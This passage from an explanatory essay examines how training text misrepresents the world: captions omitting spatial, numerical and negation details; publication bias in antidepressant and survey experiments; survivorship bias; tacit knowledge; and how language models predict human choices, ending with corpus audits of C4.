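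- **Space.** "A cat and a dog" is usually enough. "A cat left of a dog" gives the position undue importance and raises the question of whose left is meant.
- **Time.** Under a photograph of a boy throwing a ball, the fact that the ball will fall is too obvious to write. Other events before or after the picture are unknown to the writer.
- **Number.** Counting six cats takes effort, and few readers care whether there were six or "a group".
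- **Negation.** Without some special reason, nobody captions a picture of a cat and a dog with "there are no parrots".

To test this, they searched several sets of captions for keywords, then read 100 matches for each kind of information in each set to see how many were genuine. In "Jeans under $25", for example, the spatial keyword "under" refers to price. They estimated that 0.1 per cent of captions in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captions from the web, had real spatial content. The word "black" appears in 3.2 per cent.

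The 0.1 per cent covers only "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of". The researchers dropped "on" because web captions use it overwhelmingly in phrases such as "on sale", and they did not count "behind" or "next to". One caption in a thousand is still about two million captions, so the estimate alone can't show that a model had too few examples to learn from.

Kamath and colleagues therefore tested whether models could choose the right description of an image, or the right number of objects in it. The table shows some of the results next to the estimates for LAION. OpenCLIP models, which score how well a caption fits an image, were trained only on LAION. Molmo is an open model that can write answers, and its developers had asked people to describe positions and counts. OpenAI has not published the training data for o1.

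| | Space | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of LAION captions with real content of this kind | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, correct answers | 26.0% | 60.0% | 13.2% | 59.0% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 83.8% | 41.3% | 80.5% |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 11.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On average, the open models scored 54 points lower than people. OpenCLIP did worse than guessing on negation because it ignored the word "not" and gave higher scores to captions that named things visible in the picture.

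More data did little to help OpenCLIP with space, time, negation or counting, although its errors on ordinary object recognition fell steeply. The researchers compared 32 versions, trained on sets of 80 million, 400 million or two billion captioned images. More computation did not improve performance on space and time, and errors on negation stayed at about 87 per cent. Counting improved, but so slowly that, on this trend, reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computation.

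Adding captions translated into English from other languages did not help either. With them, one OpenCLIP model's score fell from 30.6 to 27.4 per cent on space and from 43.4 to 23.3 per cent on number, though it rose from 11.5 to 15.5 per cent on negation. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of every language leave out these kinds of information. The result supports that conclusion only indirectly, because it comes from a model's scores, not a count of what the translated captions contain.

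The evidence for the title's claim about scale is strong for OpenCLIP but weaker for other models. OpenCLIP learns by matching each caption to its own image among many others, and it can usually do this from the main objects alone, so it may ignore "left of" even when a caption includes it. Models that write answers did better, and enlarging one of them, LLaVA-1.5, from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised its spatial score from 37.6 to 61.7 per cent. The strongest models compared, all from 2024, scored nearly as well as people on space and time. Their developers keep the training data secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of this came from scale and how much from data collected to teach these skills.

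The best evidence that writers choose to omit these things comes from changing their instructions. Kamath and colleagues gave people the same 100 photographs with one of four sets of instructions. Under the original instructions for COCO, an older set of captions, 8 captions had spatial content, 23 a count, 2 a negation and 2 a reference to time. Under new instructions that requested all four, the figures were 14, 39, 52 and 44. COCO's instructions told people not to describe the past or future, which could explain its low figure for time, but two other sets of instructions without that ban produced only 0 and 1 such captions. Short captions don't explain the lack of negation and time either, because neither appeared when the researchers kept the COCO instructions but required at least 50 words, although the shares of captions with counts and spatial terms roughly doubled.

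They could not afford to collect captions on this scale and train a new model on them, so they trained LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 examples. Of these, 39 per cent involved counting, the same share their instructions had produced. The model's counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent, compared with 50.7 per cent after training on the same amount of data with the usual share of counting examples. This small gain shows that the proportion of counting examples matters. However, the extra examples came from an existing set of counting questions, so the experiment did not test captions written under the new instructions.

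Captions written by a model can have the same problem. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training data and was instructed to mention counts and positions. It used words for these more often than COCO's writers did, but many of its statements were wrong, such as "left of" for an object on the right.

### Facts that nobody states

Sentences without a telltale "but" can also show what writers take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs, and "I forgot the money to buy groceries" presupposes that people pay for food. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep daily, because it reports that an expectation wasn't met. Gordon and Van Durme proposed looking for such sentences as a partial remedy for reporting bias. A good learner might use them this way without instructions, because what writers assume helps predict what they will write.

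Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) formalize this argument in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, as "Ann has two dogs" entails "Ann has a dog". A speaker who follows Grice has little reason to add the second sentence after the first, because it takes effort and conveys nothing new. The test compares the probability of the second sentence after the first with its probability after itself, where it certainly adds nothing. If the two probabilities are equal, the first sentence entails the second. Merrill and colleagues prove that this test works for a model that has learned the text distribution perfectly, so an omission can carry information.

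The proof assumes that writers weigh information against effort in the way the theory describes. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) sets out the assumptions, including that speakers try to limit the effort each sentence takes. Real people sometimes repeat themselves for good reasons, as the redundant colour words show. The result also concerns relations between sentences, not how often things happen. A model could learn that a crash entails an accident without learning how many journeys end in a crash.

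Experiments on grammar show that models learn from indirect evidence. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) removed direct examples of 15 grammatical patterns from training text, then identified the 60,000 remaining sentences that most influenced what models learned about each pattern. Removing those sentences as well reduced accuracy more than removing a matched random group did, for every pattern and all five models. Facts about the world may be harder to learn indirectly, because a grammatical rule affects many sentences, while the number of safe car journeys affects very few.

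We therefore can't infer what a model will answer from counts of mentions. "Murdered" may be more common than "breathed" overall, but a model predicts words in context, and after "The doctor checked that the patient was still" it should strongly prefer "breathing" to "murdering". Bergey's results also show that models can respond differently to text with the same bias. For 109 nouns, she checked whether models rated a typical adjective above an atypical one. BERT did so for 66 and the much larger GPT-3 for 96. Size may not be the only reason for the difference, because BERT had to fill a blank before the noun, as in "___ apple", while GPT-3 was asked directly how common the feature was.

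## The published scientific record against the studies that were run

In a few fields, there is a list of every study that scientists ran. Comparing that list with the journals directly measures publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive or striking results to be written up and published more often than others. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the file drawer problem in 1979. In his worst case, which Sparks (2009) retells in *Prying Open the File Drawer*, journals contain only the 5 per cent of studies that found an effect by chance, while the 95 per cent that found nothing stay in researchers' file drawers. The 5 per cent comes from the usual test of statistical significance, which a result passes if data at least that extreme would occur less than 5 per cent of the time when there is no real effect.

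### Antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), specify in advance how it will analyse them, and submit the results. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used the FDA's records as the full list of trials. They searched for a journal article on each of 74 trials, which covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients. When they found none, they asked the manufacturer whether one existed, if necessary by certified letter.

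| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

The FDA judged 51 per cent of the trials positive, but 94 per cent of those published in journals appeared to be. The odds form of the selection formula explains most of the gap. Positive trials were about 12 times as likely as the others to be published with their result unchanged, which moves the odds from roughly 1 to 1 up to 37 to 3. Another 11 trials were published with a changed result, which raises the odds to 48 to 3. In each of those 11 articles, the writers presented a favourable result as if it were the main one, and in nine they left out the result that the company had originally promised to report.

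Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, measured as the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. In the FDA's data, the effect size was 0.31 for all trials, 0.37 for those published in journals and 0.15 for those that were not. In the journals' figures, it was 0.41. The missing trials therefore account for about 0.06 of the inflation, and how the published trials were reported accounts for about 0.04. The drugs still beat placebo in the full FDA data, but by about a quarter less than in the journals. The comparison can't show whether companies held back the missing articles or editors rejected them.

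Abstracts made the drugs look even better than full articles did. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* covers 105 antidepressant trials, including these 74. Of the 52 with negative or questionable results, 25 were published in a journal. Ten of those were reported as positive, and five more had an abstract that concluded the treatment worked. Only ten of the 52 had an abstract that didn't hide the result. This matters for a training corpus because many journals charge for the full text but make the abstract free.

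The bias has since shrunk. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals reported 47 per cent of the negative trials as negative, up from 11 per cent for the older drugs, and the inflation in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. The inflation disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Every trial of the two newest drugs had appeared with its true result. Rules on registering trials had tightened by then, and the newer trials were about three times as large. A model may therefore learn a more inflated effect for Prozac, approved in 1987, than for a drug approved in 2013, and the same correction would not suit both.

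### Experiments that nobody wrote up

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) used a similar list of survey experiments in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*. TESS, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs experiments for researchers on representative samples of Americans, for example to test whether a question's wording changes people's answers. It accepts fewer than a quarter of proposals and requires samples large enough to detect the expected effect, so a null result is unlikely to mean the study was bad. Franco and colleagues traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012 and emailed the researchers when they could find no paper. They classified each result by whether the researchers considered their hypotheses supported.

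| | Null results | Mixed results | Strong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 48 | 82 | 91 |
| Never written up | 65% | 12% | 4% |
| Published | 21% | 49% | 62% |
| Published, among those written up | 59% | 56% | 64% |

The last row shows that once researchers had written a paper, its result made little difference to its chances of publication. Most of the selection happened before any editor was involved. A rejected manuscript may still be on its author's website, where a crawler can find it. But an experiment that nobody writes up leaves almost no text, so a larger crawl will not recover the result.

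Editors may still have indirectly influenced the decision not to write up a null result. Of 26 researchers who explained that decision, 15 thought that nobody would publish the result, and nine had turned to other projects. Two later published papers that supported their original hypothesis using smaller and less representative samples, so the literature contains those weaker studies but not the stronger ones that contradicted them.

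### Deciding before the result is known

With a registered report, a journal reviews the plan of a study and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the result. Scheel, Schijen and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 of these reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

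This comparison is weaker evidence of bias than the other two because the two groups contain different studies. Researchers may choose registered reports for replications, or for hypotheses they doubt, which would lower the success rate even if the ordinary papers were unbiased. But a 96 per cent success rate is implausible even without the comparison. In *Positive result rates in psychology*, Scheel points out that psychology studies are notorious for low power (the chance of detecting a real effect). If average power were 50 per cent, only half of the studies would succeed even if every hypothesis were true.

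### How an effect of 0.2 becomes 0.5

Suppose a treatment has a true effect size of 0.2, and a thousand teams each compare 50 treated people with 50 untreated ones. Their estimates will scatter around 0.2 with a standard error of about √(2/50), which is also 0.2. To be significant, a positive estimate must exceed 1.96 × 0.2, or 0.39. This is almost twice the true effect, so every team that gets a significant positive result has overestimated the effect.

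About 17 per cent of the teams will get one. If journals publish only those, the average published effect is the mean of the part of a normal curve above the cut-off:

0.2 + 0.2 × φ(0.96) / [1 − Φ(0.96)] ≈ 0.50.

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve, Φ is the area under the curve to the left of a point, and 0.96 is the distance from the true effect to the cut-off in standard errors. The next table repeats the calculation for a treatment with no effect and for larger studies.

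| True effect | People per group | Published studies per 1,000 run | Average published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 170 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 885 | 0.21 |

The averages in the first two rows are almost the same, although one treatment works and the other doesn't. The one that works has more papers, but a reader who doesn't know how many teams ran studies can't tell whether 25 papers is a lot. Large studies nearly remove the problem, because few of their estimates of a real effect fall below the cut-off.

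Real selection is less strict. If null results were published a third as often as significant ones, roughly the ratio in the TESS experiments, the average in the first case would be 0.27. Readers can look for warning signs, such as larger effects in smaller studies, but Turner and colleagues wrote in 2008 that no available test could reliably detect this kind of bias or rule it out.

### Models that predict experiments

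A model that learns from journals without correcting for selective publication should expect most experiments to succeed and should overestimate their effects. This is hard to test because the model's training data may include the paper that reports the experiment. *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies* points out that the model could then repeat the published data.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by including unpublished experiments. They collected 70 preregistered American survey experiments and asked GPT-4 to answer as various members of the public would under each condition. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. In the final version, published in *Nature*, the correlation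 was still high for experiments that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so memory can't be the whole explanation.

However, the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the *Nature* paper. The correlation could still be high, because doubling every prediction doesn't change it. GPT-4's predictions could be used to choose the more persuasive of two messages, but not to judge whether either was worth sending. The error might have been less visible if the predictions had been compared with ordinary journal articles, which also report effects that are too large.

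Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in about 150 published psychology experiments. It reproduced roughly three quarters of the main effects. But where the original researchers had found no significant effect, GPT-4's answers produced one about 70 per cent of the time. Some of the original studies may have been too small to detect a real effect, though hardly enough of them to explain such a high rate.

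Luo and colleagues (2024) showed models and experts two versions of a neuroscience abstract, one real and one with altered results, and asked them to pick the real one. Models were right 81 per cent of the time and neuroscientists 63 per cent, as Neuroscience News reports in *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*. A version trained further on neuroscience reached 86 per cent. But the right answer was always a published result, so a model that had learned the journals' preferences would not score lower for it. The test measures how well models predict the published literature, which is close to what pretraining teaches, and provides little evidence about how well they predict unpublished experiments.

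Newer models also seem to tend not to suggest that nothing will happen. In Evans (2026), *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, 6,749 scientists judged research ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own recent papers. No model proposed a null hypothesis unprompted, while human researchers did so more freely. This is consistent with an inherited bias but doesn't prove one, because people who ask for research ideas usually want interesting ones. A model may leave out null hypotheses for that reason, even if it would predict a null result when asked.

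Evans also analysed 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 and found that claims of no effect became much rarer after the release of ChatGPT. The timing alone doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the decline. If it did, future models will learn from an even more selective literature.

### Other reasons for inflated effects

A model trained on a complete scientific record might still double effect sizes as GPT-4 did, so publication bias may not be the cause. One reason is that simulated people are too alike. Suppose a message moves average support for a policy by 2 points on a 100-point scale. If real people's answers have a standard deviation of 20, the effect size is 2/20, or 0.1. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 10, the same shift gives an effect size of 0.2.

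There is good evidence of such uniformity outside experiments. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, compares simulated answers with those of real respondents for the Pew Research Center. The simulated respondents were almost unanimous on some questions and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. Opinion polls don't depend on significant results for publication the way experiments do, so publication bias is unlikely to have caused either problem.

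Uniform answers could also explain much of what Cui, Li and Zhou found. When answers hardly vary, even a trivial difference between two conditions becomes statistically significant. A simulated participant also processes every word of the instructions, whereas a real one may be distracted.

Comparing raw differences would help separate these explanations. If GPT-4 predicts a shift of 4 points where people moved by 2, too little variation can't be the reason, but exaggerated attention or inherited bias still could be. Isolating publication bias would require training otherwise identical models with and without the missing null results, or at least checking whether the inflation is worse in fields where selection is stronger.

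Training on participants' answers instead of papers about them partly avoids the problem. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues further trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments. On studies the models had not seen, the best model's predictions matched the spread of human answers 36 per cent better. These responses include those of people whom a treatment didn't affect, but the collection contains only experiments that were openly available.

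### Corrections in the same corpus

Models are also trained on published criticism of the record. A model trained on Turner's 2008 paper could reproduce the finding that journals overstated the effect of antidepressants by about a third. Replication results are published too. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) describes a large project, reported in *Nature*, with similar success rates in economics, education, business, sociology and political science. Anyone who asks a current model whether a surprising finding from a small study is likely to replicate may well get a sceptical answer.

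What the model has learned about exaggerated findings will not necessarily affect its other answers. If a prompt begins like the results section of a paper, the model is likely to continue it the way results sections usually continue, by reporting an effect. When the model simulates a study participant, it isn't asked about replication. The evidence that GPT-4 ranks effects well but doubles their size suggests that this knowledge does not fully correct its simulations.

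Corrections are also selected. Replicators tend to choose well-known findings, and a failure to replicate a famous result gets far more attention than one more success. Some unpublished results are on public registers, but the registers are incomplete. Turner and colleagues noted in 2022 that American authorities had let more than $5 billion in fines for late or missing trial results go uncollected. For the eight oldest drugs in the 2008 study, the FDA supplied its reviews on paper, and only in response to freedom of information requests, so a web crawler could not have fetched them then.

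### Successful firms and famous people

Outside science, attempts are seldom registered, so failures can vanish more completely. Survivorship bias is the error of judging only from the cases that lasted or succeeded because the others left little record. Investment funds are an exception, since old directories list the ones that later closed. In *Returns from Investing in Equity Mutual Funds 1971 to 1991* (1995), the economist Burton Malkiel compared American share funds still open in 1991 with all those that had existed over the previous decade. The survivors had returned about 17.1 per cent a year and all funds about 15.7 per cent, so looking only at the survivors would have overstated the average return by about 1.4 percentage points a year.

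Business writing is harder to check in this way, but the same selection can make a dangerous strategy look wise. Suppose 1,000 firms take big risks and 1,000 are cautious. Of the risk-takers, 50 become famous and 700 go bankrupt. Of the cautious firms, 10 become famous and 200 go bankrupt. If authors write only about famous companies, 50 of their 60 examples will be risk-takers, and none of the 900 bankruptcies will appear. Readers may correctly conclude that risk-takers are more likely to become famous, but they won't learn that risk-takers are also three and a half times as likely to go bankrupt. Real business writing does include spectacular collapses, so it covers both extremes better than it covers ordinary failures, such as a shop that closes quietly after two years.

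Biographers usually choose people who have already succeeded and look back for habits that explain their success. Readers learn how common a habit is among successful people, but they would rather know how often people with the habit succeed. Suppose 10,000 aspiring novelists keep writing after repeated rejection and 90 of them become well known, while another 10,000 give up early and 10 of them become well known for a book they had already finished. Biographies of these 100 novelists would show that 90 per cent persisted. A model that learned from them could repeat that figure correctly and still badly mislead a writer who wanted to know her chances if she persisted, which are 0.9 per cent.

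## Writing compared with speech, private life and skilled practice

Regulators and funders keep lists of some experiments, but no similar list exists for everyday life. To find out what writing leaves out about everyday life, researchers need a second record, such as recorded conversations, time-use diaries or visits to laboratories.

### Conversation

Most people talk far more than they write, and hardly anyone transcribes everyday talk, though linguists have recorded samples of it. In 1988 Douglas Biber compared spoken and written English by counting 67 grammatical features, such as contractions, pronouns and passives. Some of these tend to occur together. For example, a text with many contractions usually also has many uses of "I" and "you". Biber used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds such groups, and identified six dimensions. A text's score on a dimension is the sum of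 its standardised counts for the features at one end, minus the sum for those at the other.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), which uses Biber's method to study writing by models, lists his six dimensions. One runs from involved language, in which people address each other and express feelings, to mainly informational language. The others contrast narrative with non-narrative text, references that depend on the situation ("over there") with explicit ones, open persuasion with neutral exposition, abstract with non-abstract information, and sentences elaborated on the spot with tightly integrated ones.

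No dimension cleanly separates speech from writing. Kinds of speech resemble each other because all speakers have to find their words in real time, whereas writing ranges from dense scientific reports to chatty letters and dialogue in novels. A model can therefore learn much of the grammar of talk from forums and fiction. Biber and Gray (2011), in *Is conversation more grammatically complex than academic writing?*, found that conversation is more complex than academic writing by the traditional measure, the number of clauses embedded in other clauses.

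But Biber's dimensions measure how people talk, not what they talk about. A novelist can imitate the grammar of a real quarrel but will probably choose one that advances the plot. Transcripts of real conversations would add quarrels about things like the washing-up, but transcripts of interviews, speeches and broadcasts are much easier to find than transcripts of talk at home. Researchers have neglected ordinary talk too. Biber, Conrad and colleagues noted in *Speaking and writing in the university* that studies of academic language had mostly covered research articles and lectures and had virtually ignored study groups. Transcripts would not remove reporting bias, since parents talking to their children also tend to mention unusual features, and they leave out the scene that readers need to understand a sentence such as "put that one over there".

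### Conduct that people hide or misreport

Social desirability bias is people's tendency to report what others will approve of instead of what they did. Researchers can measure it when they have a better record of the same conduct. In 1993 the sociologists Kirk Hadaway, Penny Long Marler and Mark Chaves compared what Americans told pollsters about going to church with counts of people at services, and found that actual attendance was about half what people reported. Five years later, Stanley Presser and Linda Stinson reported that claims of weekly attendance fell by about a third when people described everything they had done the day before, as in a time-use diary, instead of answering an interviewer's question about church. Researchers who match surveys with official turnout records likewise find people who say they voted but didn't.

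Misreporting, unlike the selection described so far, can distort a survey even when it reaches everyone. Suppose 20 people in 100 went to church last week, and a quarter of the other 80 say that they went. A survey of all 100 will put attendance at 40 per cent. Reweighting cannot correct this error, because the sample is already representative and some of its answers are false.

Much public writing carries the writer's name, which gives the writer another reason to try to look good. Anonymity on forums weakens that motive but also makes it easier to invent things. People typing a search have almost no audience. The economist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz compared American regions by how often people there searched Google for a racial slur, and estimated that racial prejudice reduced Barack Obama's share of the vote by about four percentage points in 2008 and 2012. Estimates based on surveys had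 been smaller. His estimate rests on differences between regions, so it cannot show how any individual searcher voted. Individual search histories rarely appear on the open web, so a text predictor learns little from them directly.

### Skills that are hard to write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. A cyclist, for example, keeps her balance without being able to explain how. Even an honest writer who is willing to help may not know what to write about such a skill.

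In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how such knowledge spreads among physicists. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced a new gas laser in 1970, and in 1971 Collins interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, although several had tried. They learned through visits, telephone calls and colleagues who moved between laboratories, and often failed even after a visit.

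Collins later gave an example of what the articles left out, in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. The laser needed a large, heavy capacitor. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the top electrode. Those who had only a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench, which made the connecting lead so long that its inductance (its opposition to changes in current) stopped the laser from working.

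Written instructions could also make the work seem to require more precision than it did. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining, which another group found impossibly difficult. But a British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

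Laboratories left some details out deliberately because they were competing, and a scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article never contains enough to let anyone else do the work. Collins's evidence therefore mixes secrets, details that nobody had realised were important, and skills that nobody could describe. He later divided tacit knowledge into three types, which Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* lists as relational, somatic and collective. Relational knowledge could be written down but isn't, because of how people deal with one another. Somatic knowledge depends on the body, and collective knowledge comes from living in a society. Text can supply relational knowledge once somebody writes it down. For example, a current model may well be able to describe the capacitor problem, because Collins explained it in print.

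In a second case, Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal vibrates. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge, such as how to make a support that absorbs none of the crystal's energy. We can't infer from two difficult experiments what share of skill in general goes unwritten, and Collins acknowledges that somebody might have built the laser from articles.

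### Predicting how people gamble

If writing gives an incomplete picture of conduct, a model trained on it may mispredict what people do. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking several models to predict recorded human choices in 9,831 problems. Each problem was a choice between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of winning $10. In a classic theory of rational choice, people take the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of the gamble's payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.

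| | Correlation with the choice that maximises expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | – |
| GPT-4o, answering at once | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step first | 0.94 | 0.61 |

After reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that people would nearly always take the gamble with the higher expected value. These predictions were still better than its immediate answers, which were noisy. Liu and colleagues got similar results when they asked what share of people would choose each gamble. This is evidence against the explanation that the model named the most likely choice even when its estimate was that many people would choose otherwise, a confusion of tasks like the one Wagner and Abend describe. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had done.

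Liu and colleagues suggest that editors remove mistakes from books and news before models see them, which would make this a selection effect. Their experiment didn't test this, because it did not vary the training text. Models may instead have learned what writers believe about other people. In a second task, inferring someone's preferences from their choices, GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants, who also tend to assume that others act rationally. Step-by-step reasoning may matter too, since it encourages models to calculate expected values. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models of several families and sizes choose more rationally when they reason first.

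Post-training is another possible cause. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 base models and post-trained versions from the same developers predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money. The base model's probabilities correlated better with the decisions in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The researchers argue that post-training makes models predict behaviour that people approve of, whereas real players bluff and retaliate. However, post-trained models were the better predictors about twice as often as base models on simple lotteries and four times as often on single-round games. Since Liu and colleagues used lotteries, post-training alone is unlikely to explain their result.

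A larger comparison, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), used 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. Post-training made models worse at predicting these responses in every type of experiment and in all three model families tested. The average loss was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But in Alibaba's Qwen family, the loss from instruction training grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, and post-training undid part of that gain. An error seen only in a chatbot may therefore come from post-training rather than from the training text.

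Tests of the newest models mostly examine the models' own choices. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a guaranteed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, which pays 10 on average. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, which is cautious, and GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.49, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than other recent models, so more capable models aren't always risk-neutral.

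Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models, including GPT 5.4, choose between standard and premium products. Like people, every model chose the premium product more often when the prompt suggested pleasure than when it suggested a routine purchase. According to the theory they tested, people do this because they care less about price and more about quality when buying for pleasure, but only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and prompt type showed both changes. A model that chooses differently from people might still predict their choices correctly, so neither study directly updates Liu and colleagues' finding.

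### Training on recorded choices

Another way to find out what text lacks is to add records of behaviour and see whether predictions improve. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* with a model called Centaur. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and turned 160 psychology experiments into text. The transcripts contain 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants, in order, along with the instructions and what each participant saw. The researchers kept Llama's parameters fixed and trained extra ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the total. They scored the model only on its predictions of the human choices.

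On participants left out of training, the average log loss was 0.58 for Llama and 0.44 for Centaur. This means that Llama typically assigned a probability of 56 per cent to the choice a person made, and Centaur 64 per cent. Cognitive models that psychologists designed for particular experiments had an average loss of 0.56, only slightly better than Llama's. Centaur also improved on Llama in logical reasoning, a kind of task that was not in its training data, with a loss of 1.65 compared with 1.92.

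Critics doubt that Centaur learned much about the tasks themselves. When it predicts a choice, its input includes the participant's earlier ones, and people often repeat or alternate their answers. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, by Xie and Zhu, attributes much of Centaur's advantage to such patterns. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models in all four tasks. It did so in two of them even when Liu and Ding deleted everything except the choices.

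Centaur did best with the original instructions, so it must have made some use of them. Predicting other keys despite the instruction to answer "J" was also reasonable, because the rest of the transcript showed people pressing other keys. And people do have habits of repeating or alternating their choices, which they rarely write about. The criticism therefore weakens the claim that Centaur learned how people think about each task, but the choices may still have supplied something missing from text.

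Critics also object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mental mechanisms. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. The second objection matters more for prediction, because it suggests that Centaur can fail badly outside its training conditions.

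The experiments are also a selected record. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their participants come disproportionately from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) populations. They also had to leave out experiments that can't be expressed in words. Participants know that researchers will see their answers. So Centaur's training adds many small choices to what a model can learn from, but little about private conduct or manual skill.

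### What people tell chatbots

Conversations with chatbots now record some matters that people might once have discussed only with a friend, or with nobody. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes a 2025 study of 1.5 million conversations. According to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, over 70 per cent of messages were unrelated to work, and 1.9 per cent were about relationships and personal reflection. That 1.9 per cent amounts to about 48 million messages a day. Other private matters may be counted under practical guidance, the largest category.

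These logs aren't public, so a web crawler can't fetch the conversations, although a chatbot company may train on them where its terms and its users' settings allow. The HBS AI Institute notes that even the researchers never saw what users had written.

People who don't use chatbots are missing from the logs, and *What ChatGPT Users Want* also left out business accounts. Users aged 18 to 25 sent 46 per cent of the messages in the study, so older people's lives are thinly covered. The mix of users also changes quickly. Among messages from users whose names suggested a sex, the share from women rose from 37 per cent in January 2024 to 52 per cent in June 2025. If questions about a topic became more common over those months, the reason might be that different people were asking.

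Even regular chatbot users write mainly when they want something. A couple who settle an argument over breakfast send no message about it. A man who asks how to apologise to his wife may never report whether he did, and he may describe the argument in a way that makes him look reasonable.

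## Audits of who, where and what large corpora contain

Some developers publish the corpora they train on, so researchers can count what is in them instead of inferring it from people's writing habits. Auditors first choose a unit to count, which may be the document, the token or the author. They usually then take a sample, since a corpus can hold billions of documents. Few web pages state their author, place and date in machine-readable form, so auditors infer these from proxies, such as the country code at the end of a web address.

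### Documents or tokens

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4, a corpus of English pages that Google researchers had filtered from Common Crawl's April 2019 release. One filter deleted every page that contained a word from a blocklist of terms considered obscene or offensive. The filter's measured effect varies greatly with the unit of measurement.

| | Documents | Tokens | Tokens per document |
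|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion | 501 |
| After the blocklist | 365 million | 156 billion | 427 |
| Removed | 8% | 21% | about 1,400 |

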